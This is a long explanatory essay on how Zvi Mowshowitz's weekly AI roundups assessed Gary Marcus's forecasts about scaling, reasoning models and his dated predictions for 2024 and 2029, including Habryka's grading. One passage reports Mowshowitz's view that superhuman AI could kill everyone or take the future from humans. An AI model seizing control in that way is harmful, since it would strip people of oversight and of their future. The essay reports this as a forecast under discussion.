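# Gary Marcus's claims about AI in Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundups, 2023–2025

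## The two writers and the problem of scoring predictions

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI, software that produces text, code or pictures on request. Since before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he has argued that making this software bigger will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts across most intellectual tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz is a blogger who has published a long weekly digest of AI news since February 2023, under titles of the form "AI #N". He sometimes discusses Marcus's forecasts there, and has called some of them right, some wrong, and quite a few too vague to judge. The two writers expect different things from the technology, but they also face the problem of how to score a forecast when its author didn't specify what would count as right or wrong.

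### Language models and scaling

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text. During training, it guesses the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve later guesses. The parameters are part of a neural network, a set of connected arithmetic units that loosely resembles a network of nerve cells. Nobody writes grammar or facts into the model by hand. The models behind ChatGPT are LLMs. LLMs produce fluent text, but they also hallucinate, which means they present false statements as fact.

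Scaling means improving such models by training them with more parameters, data and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had roughly a billion parameters and its GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion, and even Marcus agrees that GPT-3 was better. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in 2022 that scaling had kept working over the preceding decade even though people kept expecting it to stop. But he gave close to even odds that a big enough network would develop human-style reasoning without a fundamentally new design.

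Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, are LLMs trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. They had a crude precursor in 2022, when people noticed that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised GPT-3's scores on a couple of well-known problem sets. That June, Marcus wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that his regular collaborator Ernest Davis had broken the trick on his first try, by asking when Sally's dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3 allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow, and answered nine months. Reasoning models learn to work step by step during training, so they don't need the phrase, and they use more computation on each answer.

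### Marcus's case against pure LLMs

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. According to GBH's short biography *Gary Marcus*, he founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought. In 1992 he wrote a monograph on how children acquire language, and he later wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019, with Davis) and *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024). He comments on the industry in a newsletter, "Marcus on AI".

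His technical objection is much older than ChatGPT. He described the experiment behind it to Leah Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview from late 2024. In 1998 he trained small neural networks, of a kind then popular, on one of the simplest possible tasks, which was to take a number in binary and output the same number. All the training examples were even numbers. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd numbers, which a person who understood the rule would have copied just as easily. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place.

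Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolation, filling in between familiar examples, and poor at extrapolation, applying a rule beyond them. He thinks today's far larger networks share the weakness. As further evidence, he told Hoffmann about a paper six Apple researchers had published that October. He said it similarly found that the models do well close to their training data and break down far enough from it.

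The 1998 result is clear for a toy network, but extending it to modern LLMs requires an argument by analogy, and "far enough away" from the training data is hard to measure. When that data includes much of the public internet, fewer of the questions people ask lie far from it. So Marcus could be right about the mechanism and still underestimate how useful the next model will be.

His remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or symbols like those in older AI programs. He compares the pairing to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, with LLMs as the fast, reflexive system and classical AI as the slow, deliberate one. His favourite working example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He does not claim the combination would be enough by itself.

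Marcus aims his criticism at what he calls the pure LLM, a language model working without added symbolic tools or other architectures. But in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he praised Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gave much of the credit to a 3,167-line file of conventional pattern-matching code at its centre, which he regards as classical symbolic AI. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) summarises a broader charge he made on stage later that year, that the big companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while maintaining in public that scaling will be enough.

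The position is coherent, and it means that the success of a product built around an LLM can count in Marcus's favour. But most commercial systems now surround the model with search tools, code interpreters and other ordinary software. Anyone scoring his predictions has to decide how much such software a system can include and still test his claim.

### Mowshowitz and the danger of success

Mowshowitz came to AI from other fields. He studied mathematics at Columbia, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and entered its Hall of Fame, traded at the firm Jane Street and ran a healthcare startup, according to 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a podcast recorded in February 2024. In 2020 he began writing weekly posts about Covid on his blog, "Don't Worry About the Vase". When the pandemic wound down, he joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would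 replace them, and his readers encouraged him to write them. The main version of the blog is on Substack. LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk, carries full copies, according to *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* (2023), a post for new subscribers.

Mowshowitz's interest in AI goes back to an online debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson over "foom", the idea that an AI past a certain level of ability would rapidly make itself far more capable. He thought Yudkowsky was right on the central point, though not in every detail or in his degree of confidence. In 2023, on *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called existing LLMs almost entirely a good thing. But he expects that systems that surpass people will, without great care, kill everyone or take the future out of human hands. Pressed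 for a number, he said 50%, and added that precision hardly mattered, because few sensible precautions depend on whether the figure is 10% or 90%. By July 2025, in *AI #123*, he put the chance of a supremely bad outcome above 50%.

A remark in the same roundup explains much of how Mowshowitz reads Marcus. Anthropic had let its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office, and Claude had sold goods at a loss and given discounts to nearly anyone who asked. Mowshowitz wrote that some people see such a failure and conclude that AI can't do the job, while others conclude that it can't do the job yet and can see how it will get there. He is in the second group, whereas Marcus tends to treat a failure as a sign of a basic flaw that a bigger model may hide without fixing.

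Both writers worry about AI. In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Wikipedia's article *Gary Marcus* gives his main reason as the near-term risk from mediocre, unreliable AI in wide use. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview about *Taming Silicon Valley*, quotes him in its introduction on machine-made misinformation and on kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices. Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that he would be really happy if everyone decided to pause, though he gave that almost no chance of happening within six months. He also wants governments to monitor and eventually regulate the largest training runs. Marcus mostly fears the spread of systems that work badly, while Mowshowitz's worst fears are about extremely capable ones. Mowshowitz would presumably be relieved by a long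 plateau in AI progress, so it would be a mistake to read his criticism of Marcus as support for the industry.

### How a roundup comes together

On The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz described his routine for writing the roundups. He reads through a fixed set of Twitter lists and a feed of blogs, immediately handles anything that takes under two minutes, and opens the rest in separate windows. Later he works out each item's point and which section it belongs in, and builds the post piece by piece. At the time, he was writing more than 10,000 words a week.

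The table of contents of *AI #123*, for example, has 31 headings, each with a one-line note. Some headings recur across roundups, such as "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", where "mundane utility" means everyday usefulness. Under a heading, Mowshowitz typically quotes someone's post or article and gives his verdict in anything from a few words to several paragraphs. Early roundups could be even terser. In one passage of *AI #11*, from 2023, he says only that a new programming tool seems cool before moving to the next link.

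Like everything else in the roundups, Marcus appears because somebody was talking about him that week. "Gary Marcus Predicts" is the twenty-seventh heading in *AI #123*, and its description begins with a half-apology, "I know, I know". Mowshowitz included the section because another writer had just graded Marcus's seven predictions for 2024.

Mowshowitz reacts to what he comes across, and he may never return to an item unless the topic flares up again. He makes many judgements this way, but he keeps no list of Marcus's open claims with dates and results. When he revised his welcome post in 2026, he remarked that many sections of old weekly posts were still highly relevant, but that someone would have to go through them and work out which. The claims he covers probably aren't a neutral selection either, since people argue online more about forecasts that look foolish than about ones that quietly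 came true.

The individual verdicts also need to be read with some care. In the first roundup, *AI #1*, Mowshowitz (2023) warned readers that he would sometimes state his views without explaining or defending them, and hoped that his level of confidence would be clear. On the blog's "About" page, he explains that he trims and tidies quotations, usually without marking the change, that he cannot fully check every fact, and that he often corrects a post after publication. This is reasonable for a free digest written quickly, but it means that a one-line dismissal of Marcus records a reaction on a particular day and is best checked against Marcus's own wording.

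### What makes a forecast hard to mark

Commentators in every field get away with loose predictions. In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander argues that the most one can ask of a pundit is a good record of wins and losses, then asks how anyone could measure it. He jokes that even Nostradamus would have been wrong if his predictions had been clear enough to check. The standard remedy is to state in advance the criteria for deciding whether a prediction came true. Mowshowitz, who has a trader's fondness for prediction markets, often asks for such criteria. Marcus's forecasts tend to fall short of them in a few recurring ways.

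One problem is the lack of a threshold. Suppose a commuter predicts that trains on a new line will still run late in 2030. This would be true whether there was one late train or severe delays every day. Critics will take it as a forecast of severe delays, but the commuter can always defend it by pointing to a single late train. They could avoid this dispute if the prediction were that more than one train in ten will arrive over five minutes late.

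The 2022 exchange between Alexander and Marcus stalled at this point. Alexander argued that newer models had fixed most of the failures on Marcus's published lists (a later version of GPT-3 got four of six earlier failures right), and Marcus replied that the underlying problem, the lack of any real model of the world, remained. Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find "lots of examples" of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same, so without an agreed failure rate the bet could not have tested their disagreement.

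Predictions stated as ranges raise another problem. Suppose a councillor predicts that 20 to 30 cafés will open in town next year because she thinks opening one has become easy. If sixty open, her number is wrong, but her reasoning has held up better than she expected. In *AI #123*, Mowshowitz counts a miss in either direction as a miss. That seems right as a scoring rule, since a range sets a maximum as well as a minimum, and a forecaster who only cares about the minimum can say "at least 20". But a reader would also want to know that the councillor understood the café trade rather well, which the strict score leaves out.

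Some predictions are compound, and one half can come true while the other doesn't. Suppose someone predicts that a new tram will open on time and that hardly anyone will ride it. It opens two years late, and hardly anyone rides it. Taken as one statement, the prediction is false, though most people would be inclined to give it half a mark. A compound prediction is also harder to get right than either half alone. If each half has a 70% chance of coming true and the two are independent, the whole has a 49% chance.

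Marcus's general position is that pure LLMs will fall short of AGI and that neurosymbolic methods are needed to go further. The first claim could prove true even if a quite different approach supplied what LLMs lack. A fair grader would score the two claims separately, but the final score would then depend on how finely the grader divides Marcus's predictions.

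## The claim that scaling would stop working, 2022 to mid-2025

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, the magazine Nautilus published Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, the method behind LLMs and most other recent AI. The essay made Marcus notorious in the industry, largely because of its title, and two years later he said he doubted many people had read past it. His argument was narrower than the title, and much of the disagreement over whether he was right comes from that difference.

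### The argument of the 2022 essay

Marcus was attacking the idea that bigger training runs would keep producing better AI. Many people had inferred this from a 2020 finding by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI that language models improved in a regular way as they trained on more data. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws.

Marcus thought this had "serious holes". He wrote that the laws were only observations and, unlike gravity, might stop holding. He compared them to Moore's law, the trend in computer chips that lasted for decades and then arguably slowed. He also objected that Kaplan's team had measured how well a model predicts the words in a sentence, and a model could keep improving at that without coming to understand what the sentence means. As an example, he and Davis had given GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass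 of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the person drinks it and is now dead.

Marcus then suggested, much more tentatively, that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". DeepMind had tested models larger than GPT-3 and found that scaling helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Google researchers had found that making such models bigger made them more fluent but no more trustworthy.

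The rest of the essay argues for hybrid systems. Its strongest evidence is a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new maze every time, so players can't memorise it. A program built purely on symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus ended by saying he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years, because researchers were becoming more open to hybrids.

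His point about measurement is logically sound, since better word prediction doesn't guarantee understanding. But it left open how much else would improve along with word prediction, and a great deal did. His hint about diminishing returns was early at best. OpenAI was demonstrating GPT-4 to Bill Gates by August 2022, five months after the essay, and Marcus later called the leap that followed the essay a huge advance.

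### What "a wall" could mean

The title could mean that scaling alone will never reach AGI, that each increase in size will bring smaller gains than the one before, or that AI progress as a whole will stall. Scaling could produce large gains for decades and still fall short of AGI, and a slowdown in one training method needn't slow the field if another method takes over.

Marcus firmly claimed in 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI, and he has said so ever since. About a year later, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, he listed six arguments from his 2022 essay, including that hallucinations were not going away and that LLMs would not get to AGI without a new paradigm. The list did not include a claim that progress would stop. He gave the same account in a 2024 interview for Communications of the ACM, saying the essay was about why scaling wouldn't reach AGI.

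After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others mocked the title in April 2022, Marcus described the essay differently. He tweeted that it was really about compositionality, the ability to understand a whole from its parts and their arrangement. An image generator lacks this ability if it muddles a request for a red cube and a blue cube. "Compositionality *is* the wall," he wrote, but the essay barely discusses it.

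In March 2024, Marcus graded the essay for its second anniversary in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He went through about twenty statements and marked most of them "still true", a few as pending and none as false. He granted that there had been "obvious and immense progress", but said the essay hadn't been about that. He said he would only update the examples and soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all.

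Marcus graded his own work generously. Several of the statements, such as a remark that AI is a field full of hype, describe the world of 2022 and could hardly have turned out false. Still, the report card is good evidence that he did not mean to predict a general standstill, and in it he fairly concedes that the title could give that impression.

A month later, he made the claim without the "perhaps." *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (April 2024) began as a reply to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had written that the capabilities of LLMs were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study Mollick relied on had measured how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling, not how quickly capabilities were growing. According to a forum summary of the essay, his own evidence was that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had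 each been a huge leap, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo was modest. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on the New York Times word game Connections also seemed to be flattening.

He was right about Mollick's source, but his own case was weak. OpenAI had sold GPT-4 Turbo mainly as a cheaper and faster GPT-4, so it was a poor test of what a much larger training run would do. Exam scores also have to flatten as they approach 100%.

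"Diminishing returns" is an ambiguous phrase, because the scaling laws had predicted diminishing returns from the start. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by 10%, an error of 100 falls to 90, then 81, then about 73, so each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and reduces the error by less. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern therefore argues, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, that the phrase should mean results worse than the known curve predicts. Marcus's comparison of successive GPT models doesn't test for that. That November, a commenter on Mowshowitz's blog suggested that the curve might still hold but that lower prediction error might no longer bring gains users would notice. If so, Marcus's 2022 complaint about what the laws measure would have been the more prescient half of his argument.

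### November 2024 and AI #90

The best evidence for a slowdown came from leaks from the companies. Mowshowitz (2024) collected the reports in *AI #90*, subtitled "The Wall". Bloomberg had written that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was disappointing, especially at coding, and that the latest version of Google's Gemini had also fallen short of expectations. Anthropic had built Claude Opus 3.5 but held it back because the improvement didn't justify the cost. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long a leading believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Most of the money had gone into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

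Orion struggled with coding questions it hadn't been trained on, according to the press report that the economist Scott Sumner quoted in *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. Marcus had been describing much the same kind of failure since his experiments with even and odd numbers.

Marcus had declared victory a few days before the roundup, in a post titled *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns*. He quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had said that adding graphics chips at the same rate no longer brought the same gains in intelligence. He also quoted Amir Efrati of The Information, a technology news site, on slowing improvements in OpenAI's GPT models. Marcus predicted price wars, elusive profits and perhaps a financial crash.

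But Marcus, who cited the report as confirmation, left out the second half of Efrati's post, which Mowshowitz printed. There Efrati said that the sky wasn't falling and that the slowdown was prompting OpenAI to build reasoning into its models after the initial training, in the hope of continuing to improve them.

Mowshowitz gave several explanations for why the leaks were gloomy while the labs were confident. The labs' confidence might be hype. The talk of a wall might be nonsense from people impatient between model generations. Or the models might be improving well, and observers either weren't paying attention or had come to expect something ludicrous. His best guess, in the opening paragraph, was "kind of both": pure scaling was hitting a wall on its own, but progress remained rapid because companies were finding other ways to improve their models, beginning with o1.

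Mowshowitz held this view tentatively, calling himself highly uncertain about the facts and giving substantial probability to progress getting a lot harder. He was much more confident that AI would keep improving quickly for a while even if that happened. Because so many people didn't understand this, he started a section called "AI Will Improve a Lot Over Time", which he hoped to make regular.

Mowshowitz had mostly come to agree with Marcus about pre-training, based on the same leaks, but they disagreed about what would follow. Altman conceded nothing, tweeting "there is no wall" on 14 November. Garson O'Toole, who researches the history of quotations, proposed the tweet as *AI Quotation of the Year* and traced it to Marcus's title. By then the phrase was so loosely associated with Marcus that the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used it in the headline of *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting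 a Wall?*, had to add a correction crediting him.

Marcus is named a week later, in *AI #91*, in a joke by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. Achiam predicted that AI would next get better at specialised tasks and become more reliable, which most people wouldn't notice. He wrote that much was uncertain after that, and his only confident prediction was that Marcus would still be insisting in 2026 that deep learning had hit a wall.

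Mowshowitz ignored the joke and responded to the forecast by separating three kinds of progress. The first is people learning to get more out of existing models and work around their faults. He thought this alone would bring large jumps in productivity, but he also said that if nothing else improved, that would be what hitting a wall looked like. The second is developers finding more general ways to fix and enhance performance, which he thought might happen, though he couldn't tell how far it would go. The third, and the one that worries him, is improvement in the core abilities of the most advanced models. He noted that Achiam's forecast was compatible with a slowdown there. This distinction is more useful than asking whether there is a wall, because it allows for an AI boom in which core abilities stagnate. It also shows that Mowshowitz did not consider the idea of a wall absurd.

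### How reasoning models changed the question

OpenAI had released the first version of its reasoning model o1 that September. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding them for correct answers on problems a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The models also improve when they use more computation on each answer, which researchers call test-time compute. Developers could therefore now scale something other than pre-training. The think tank CFG made this the centre of its reply to the sceptics, *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, which stressed that pre-training is only one part of AI development.

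Evidence soon came from FrontierMath, a new set of problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. *AI #90* had reported that six leading models solved fewer than 2% of them, and that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. The following month, a reader returned to that roundup's comments to report that OpenAI's o3 had scored about 25%. The reader added that Tao had supposedly seen only the hardest problems, which makes his forecast look less bad, but the jump was still enormous.

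In February 2025, Marcus claimed vindication for the 2022 essay in a post titled *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He argued that the need for reasoning models proved his point, because he had said in 2022 that pure LLMs would need new techniques. He noted that the gains from reasoning models were concentrated in areas like coding and mathematics, whereas each new GPT had been better across the board. He also counted R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in favor of the neurosymbolic approach, because its training used a "rule-based reward system" to check some kinds of answers.

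Marcus also conceded that the 2022 essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". OpenAI had just released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web at length and writes a report. He immediately qualified the concession by pointing out that the tool invented numbers and got chronology wrong, such as which teams an athlete had played for and when.

The argument from new techniques works against anyone who claimed that bigger pre-training runs would be enough. The neurosymbolic argument is weaker, because DeepSeek's rules grade the model's answers during training but play no part when it later answers a user. At that point, a neural network is writing the text. "Pure scaling is hitting a wall" would have held up much better than the 2022 title, which was about deep learning, because reasoning models use deep learning throughout.

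In his public claims in 2025, Marcus kept switching between the different meanings. In February, he wrote in Fortune that "the most underreported and important story in AI right now" was the failure of pure scaling to produce AGI, after investment of around half a trillion dollars. When Meta's Llama 4 disappointed people in the spring, he said that deep learning was "finally" hitting a wall, and Mind Matters quoted his definition, "a point of diminishing results". Before GPT-5 came out in August, he wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating* that scaling "has run out (like I said it would)". In 2022, he had said that it might run out and that perhaps the process had begun.

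### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

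The researchers gave reasoning models and ordinary LLMs the same amount of computation. The ordinary models did better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both failed completely on the hardest. *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* (Dubach, 2025) picks out two stranger findings. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room to write more. And the models still failed at the same point when the researchers gave them the solution procedure.

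Marcus responded with an article titled *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, in which he connected Apple's results to his own long-standing argument and to similar problems that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati had found in o1. He mainly argued that newer models, scaled up beyond o1, still couldn't reason reliably outside the range of their training, even on classic puzzles.

Critics mostly accepted the results but disputed what they meant. O'Reilly's *Hanoi Turned Upside Down* points out that fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and that a sensible person who knew the method would still get lost doing it by hand and would write a short program instead, as the model in the article did. The arithmetic supports this objection. A solver that gets each move right 99.99% of the time, with independent errors, would finish ten disks without a mistake about 90% of the time, but fifteen disks only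 about 4%. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause a sudden collapse, though it wouldn't explain why the models cut their effort.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke questioned the choice of puzzles. He noted that developers train reasoning models on mathematics and code, so a lack of progress on toy puzzles may be as uninformative as a lack of progress on Petrarchan sonnets. He also doubted that the point of collapse was fixed. That summer, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a writer for Quanta Magazine reported feeling "intellectual whiplash" at the two results.

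They are compatible, since finding a clever proof and carrying out thousands of identical steps are different skills. Marcus can answer the point about programs, because by his definition a model that writes and runs code is no longer a pure LLM. But if a model can get past its weakness by writing twenty lines of code, we can't infer much from the weakness about what AI products will be able to do. The Apple paper is far from a knockout, though it is decent evidence that reasoning models don't execute procedures reliably by themselves. It doesn't measure the returns to scaling.

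### A market on the wall

Mowshowitz had tried to make the question precise with a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events and the price serves as a probability. The market's question is whether people will think, at the end of 2026, that deep learning had hit a wall by the end of 2025. He defined hitting a wall as underlying capabilities advancing much more slowly than in 2021–2023, and excluded economic effects, which might speed up regardless. He will settle the market himself by judging the consensus, with polling if necessary.

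His traders soon found a weakness in the definition. One asked whether it would count if each new model was better but took far more work and money for a small gain. Another said that steady but slower improvement fitted the definition. A third replied that this was only diminishing returns, which nobody would normally call a wall. They were repeating the argument about Marcus's title, this time with a written definition. "Slowed greatly" has no numerical threshold, and the comparison period includes both ChatGPT and GPT-4, so quite rapid progress could in theory still resolve the market as "yes".

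At one point the price was 23%. Another user's smaller market covers much the same question, about a "non-transient wall" between 2023 and 2025, and traders there have put the chance at 21%. Its author plans to compare the benchmark scores of the best models of 2026 with those of 2025, and will answer "no" if it is apparent that there was no significant progress. As written, that rule seems to be the wrong way round.

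As of December 2026, the prediction that AI progress as a whole would stall is plainly wrong. The best models are far ahead of those of 2023 in mathematics, programming and long independent tasks, and a consensus that deep learning hit a wall a year ago seems unlikely to form. Marcus can reply that he was making a different claim, that scaling LLMs would not bring AGI. In a post that Mind Matters quoted, he wrote that this view "has gone mainstream" and no longer needed defending. Achiam's joke about 2026 has only half come true, since Marcus praised Claude Code that April.

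## Marcus's dated predictions and how they were graded

Marcus set no deadlines for his claims about scaling, but on 10 March 2024 he tweeted seven predictions for that year, each a few words long. He expected seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, and no massive advance beyond them. AI companies would fight price wars, and none would have much of a moat, an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations. Lasting corporate adoption would be modest, and modest profits would be split seven to ten ways.

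### Three verdicts on 2024

At the turn of the year, Marcus wrote that all seven predictions were "pretty much right on the money". He said o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released, might be an exception. Otherwise, he argued, there were only incremental changes among GPT-4-level models, and OpenAI had made nothing it considered worthy of the name GPT-5. In the same review, he said he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round. He also said AI-generated misinformation had so far done less damage than he had feared.

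In 2025 Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version looked more correct in hindsight. The opposite of "price wars", for instance, is that AI companies don't often have to cut prices to stay competitive. Inverting a vague prediction at least makes the grader state what the prediction rules out. Habryka then scored each prediction between 0 and 1, for a total of 3.25 out of 7. He thought a case for 4 was reasonable and a case for 5 would be a serious stretch.

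Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Habryka in *AI #123*, in July 2025. He called two of the predictions clearly false and two clearly true, though he added that the true ones weren't the boldest. The other three depended on how their terms were defined. He judged the whole set about half right.

| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | Habryka | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | Right | 0.35 | Clearly false |
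| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Right, with a possible asterisk for o3 | 0 | Depends on definitions |
| Price wars | Right | 1 | Clearly true |
| Very little moat for anyone | Right | 0.8 | Depends on definitions |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right | 0 | Clearly false |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Right | 0.1 | Depends on definitions |
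| Total | 7 of 7 | 3.25 of 7 | About half |

### Marcus's reply to Habryka

Marcus replied in the comments under Habryka's post. He called the reading "incredibly uncharitable" and said one could nitpick almost any set of predictions the same way.

Marcus had a weak case on the number of models. Habryka counted more than 20 for 2024 on a list from the research group Epoch AI of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about the amount used to train GPT-4. Marcus conceded that his range was too low, but said that only a couple of such models existed when he made the prediction and that people were surprised to hear they would become widespread. Another commenter replied that people in Habryka's circle had expected dozens since mid-2023, based on projections of Nvidia's chip production. Marcus's prediction was better than those of his own peers but worse than those of Habryka's,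 and it would have been correct if he had written "7+" instead of setting an upper limit.

Marcus used the same range for the number of ways the profits would be split, which suggests that he was counting companies rather than models. The 20 models that Habryka listed by name came from 11 companies, so by that count Marcus missed by only one.

Marcus was angriest about GPT-5. He said that nearly everyone had thought it was imminent and that he had taken a risk by naming it as his benchmark, yet Habryka gave him no credit when it failed to appear. Someone in the thread looked up old prediction markets and found that in January 2024 traders had put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76%, so Marcus was betting against the consensus. But he took less of a risk than those odds suggest, because he had also allowed for a GPT-5 that arrived and disappointed.

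The bigger difficulty is that "no GPT-5" was only a parenthetical to the actual prediction, "no massive advance". Another commenter pointed out that this prediction could fail without a GPT-5 if the advance came under some other name. If OpenAI had called o1 "GPT-5", the same events would have produced a different grade. Habryka thought reasoning models were the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs. One user disagreed, saying that reasoning models failed in much the same ways as older models on tasks the user had tried. Another cited large gains on science questions, competition mathematics and programming by o1-pro, which came out that December.

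The second user had the better evidence, but a two-part prediction can earn half a point, as the commenter who raised the naming problem suggested. Another commenter proposed a wording that would have avoided the trouble: no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through larger pre-training as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The commenter thought this would have been fairly clearly correct, but that few people they knew would have disputed it.

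On corporate adoption, Habryka argued that every corporation was trying to put AI into its products. Marcus replied that trials aren't adoption and that many companies hadn't seen the returns they expected. Several people in the thread agreed that Habryka had counted attempts rather than adoption. Others cited two American business surveys that showed use growing by more than 70% a year, and a finding by the consultancy Bain that the average number of AI uses in production had doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. Bain's figure is the most damaging to Marcus's position, since a system in production is past the trial stage. But a doubling means little without the starting level, and nobody could know at the end of 2024 which uses would last.

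Mowshowitz and Marcus also used different baselines. Mowshowitz called the prediction false relative to almost every technological advance in modern history, whereas Marcus had compared adoption with what most people expected. Companies could easily have adopted AI faster than they adopted the telephone, but more slowly than forecasters expected in 2023.

Marcus had a stronger case on profits. Habryka had counted Nvidia, which was earning more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on their operations, and Marcus accused him of inventing his own definition. Even a commenter who rejected Marcus's complaints about the model count and GPT-5 agreed that he obviously hadn't meant hardware suppliers. Marcus's review at the turn of the year had also excluded hardware companies. But he wrote in the same review that most of the companies involved had lost money so far, which doesn't match his prediction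 of modest profits split seven to ten ways.

Full credit for the GPT-5 prediction would raise Habryka's total from 3.25 to 4.25, and half credit would raise it to 3.75. Adding half a point for adoption, because it was too early to tell, and raising profits from 0.1 to 0.5 would bring the half-credit total to 4.65. Full credit on all three disputed predictions would bring it to 6.15. Marcus can't reach 7 without the model count, which he conceded. A total between 4 and 5 seems fair, though nearly half of those points come from the predictions about prices and hallucinations, which few people would have bet against.

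### Nine predictions for 2029

*AI #123* also covers nine predictions that Marcus made for 2029. Mowshowitz noted that looking four and a half years ahead is much harder than looking nine months ahead. He found so much ambiguity in the list that he wouldn't want to turn many of the items into prediction markets.

Marcus expected the LLM race between China and the United States to be basically a tie. Mowshowitz asked which race he meant and how anyone would decide who had won. Marcus also expected slim profit margins for LLMs, but gave no figure and didn't say how many LLMs would have to be profitable. He expected some current occupations to disappear. Mowshowitz asked whether that meant a decline of 90%, 99% or 100%, but thought everyone would agree with any reasonable version.

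Two more predictions are that pure LLMs will still hallucinate and will still make stupid errors, though other architectures may do better. Mowshowitz replied that if Marcus only means the error rate will be above zero, that will probably be true even of AGI, and asked why it would matter. If Marcus means the rate won't have fallen much, Mowshowitz disagrees and would like a number. Without one, the predictions could be counted as correct if any errors remain. Marcus could also say that any system that had stopped hallucinating was no longer a "pure" LLM.

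Mowshowitz thought some of Marcus's other predictions were too safe to be interesting. Marcus predicted that specialised models would still beat general chatbots in many domains, such as board games and protein folding. Mowshowitz said this would hold even for a superintelligence, which would win an important chess game by building a better chess engine. Marcus also predicted that human experts would far outclass AI in plenty of jobs. Mowshowitz pointed out that Marcus hadn't limited this to digital work, and read it as a forecast of no singularity, the point at which runaway AI progress transforms everything.

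That last verdict is a little harsh. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Mowshowitz giving 2031 as his median date for a typical definition of AGI and saying he would have no right to be surprised if it came in 2028. Someone with those expectations can't be certain that 2029 will be ordinary. But Marcus's wording covers plumbers and surgeons as well as programmers, so his prediction would still hold after a good deal of progress in AI that works only on a computer.

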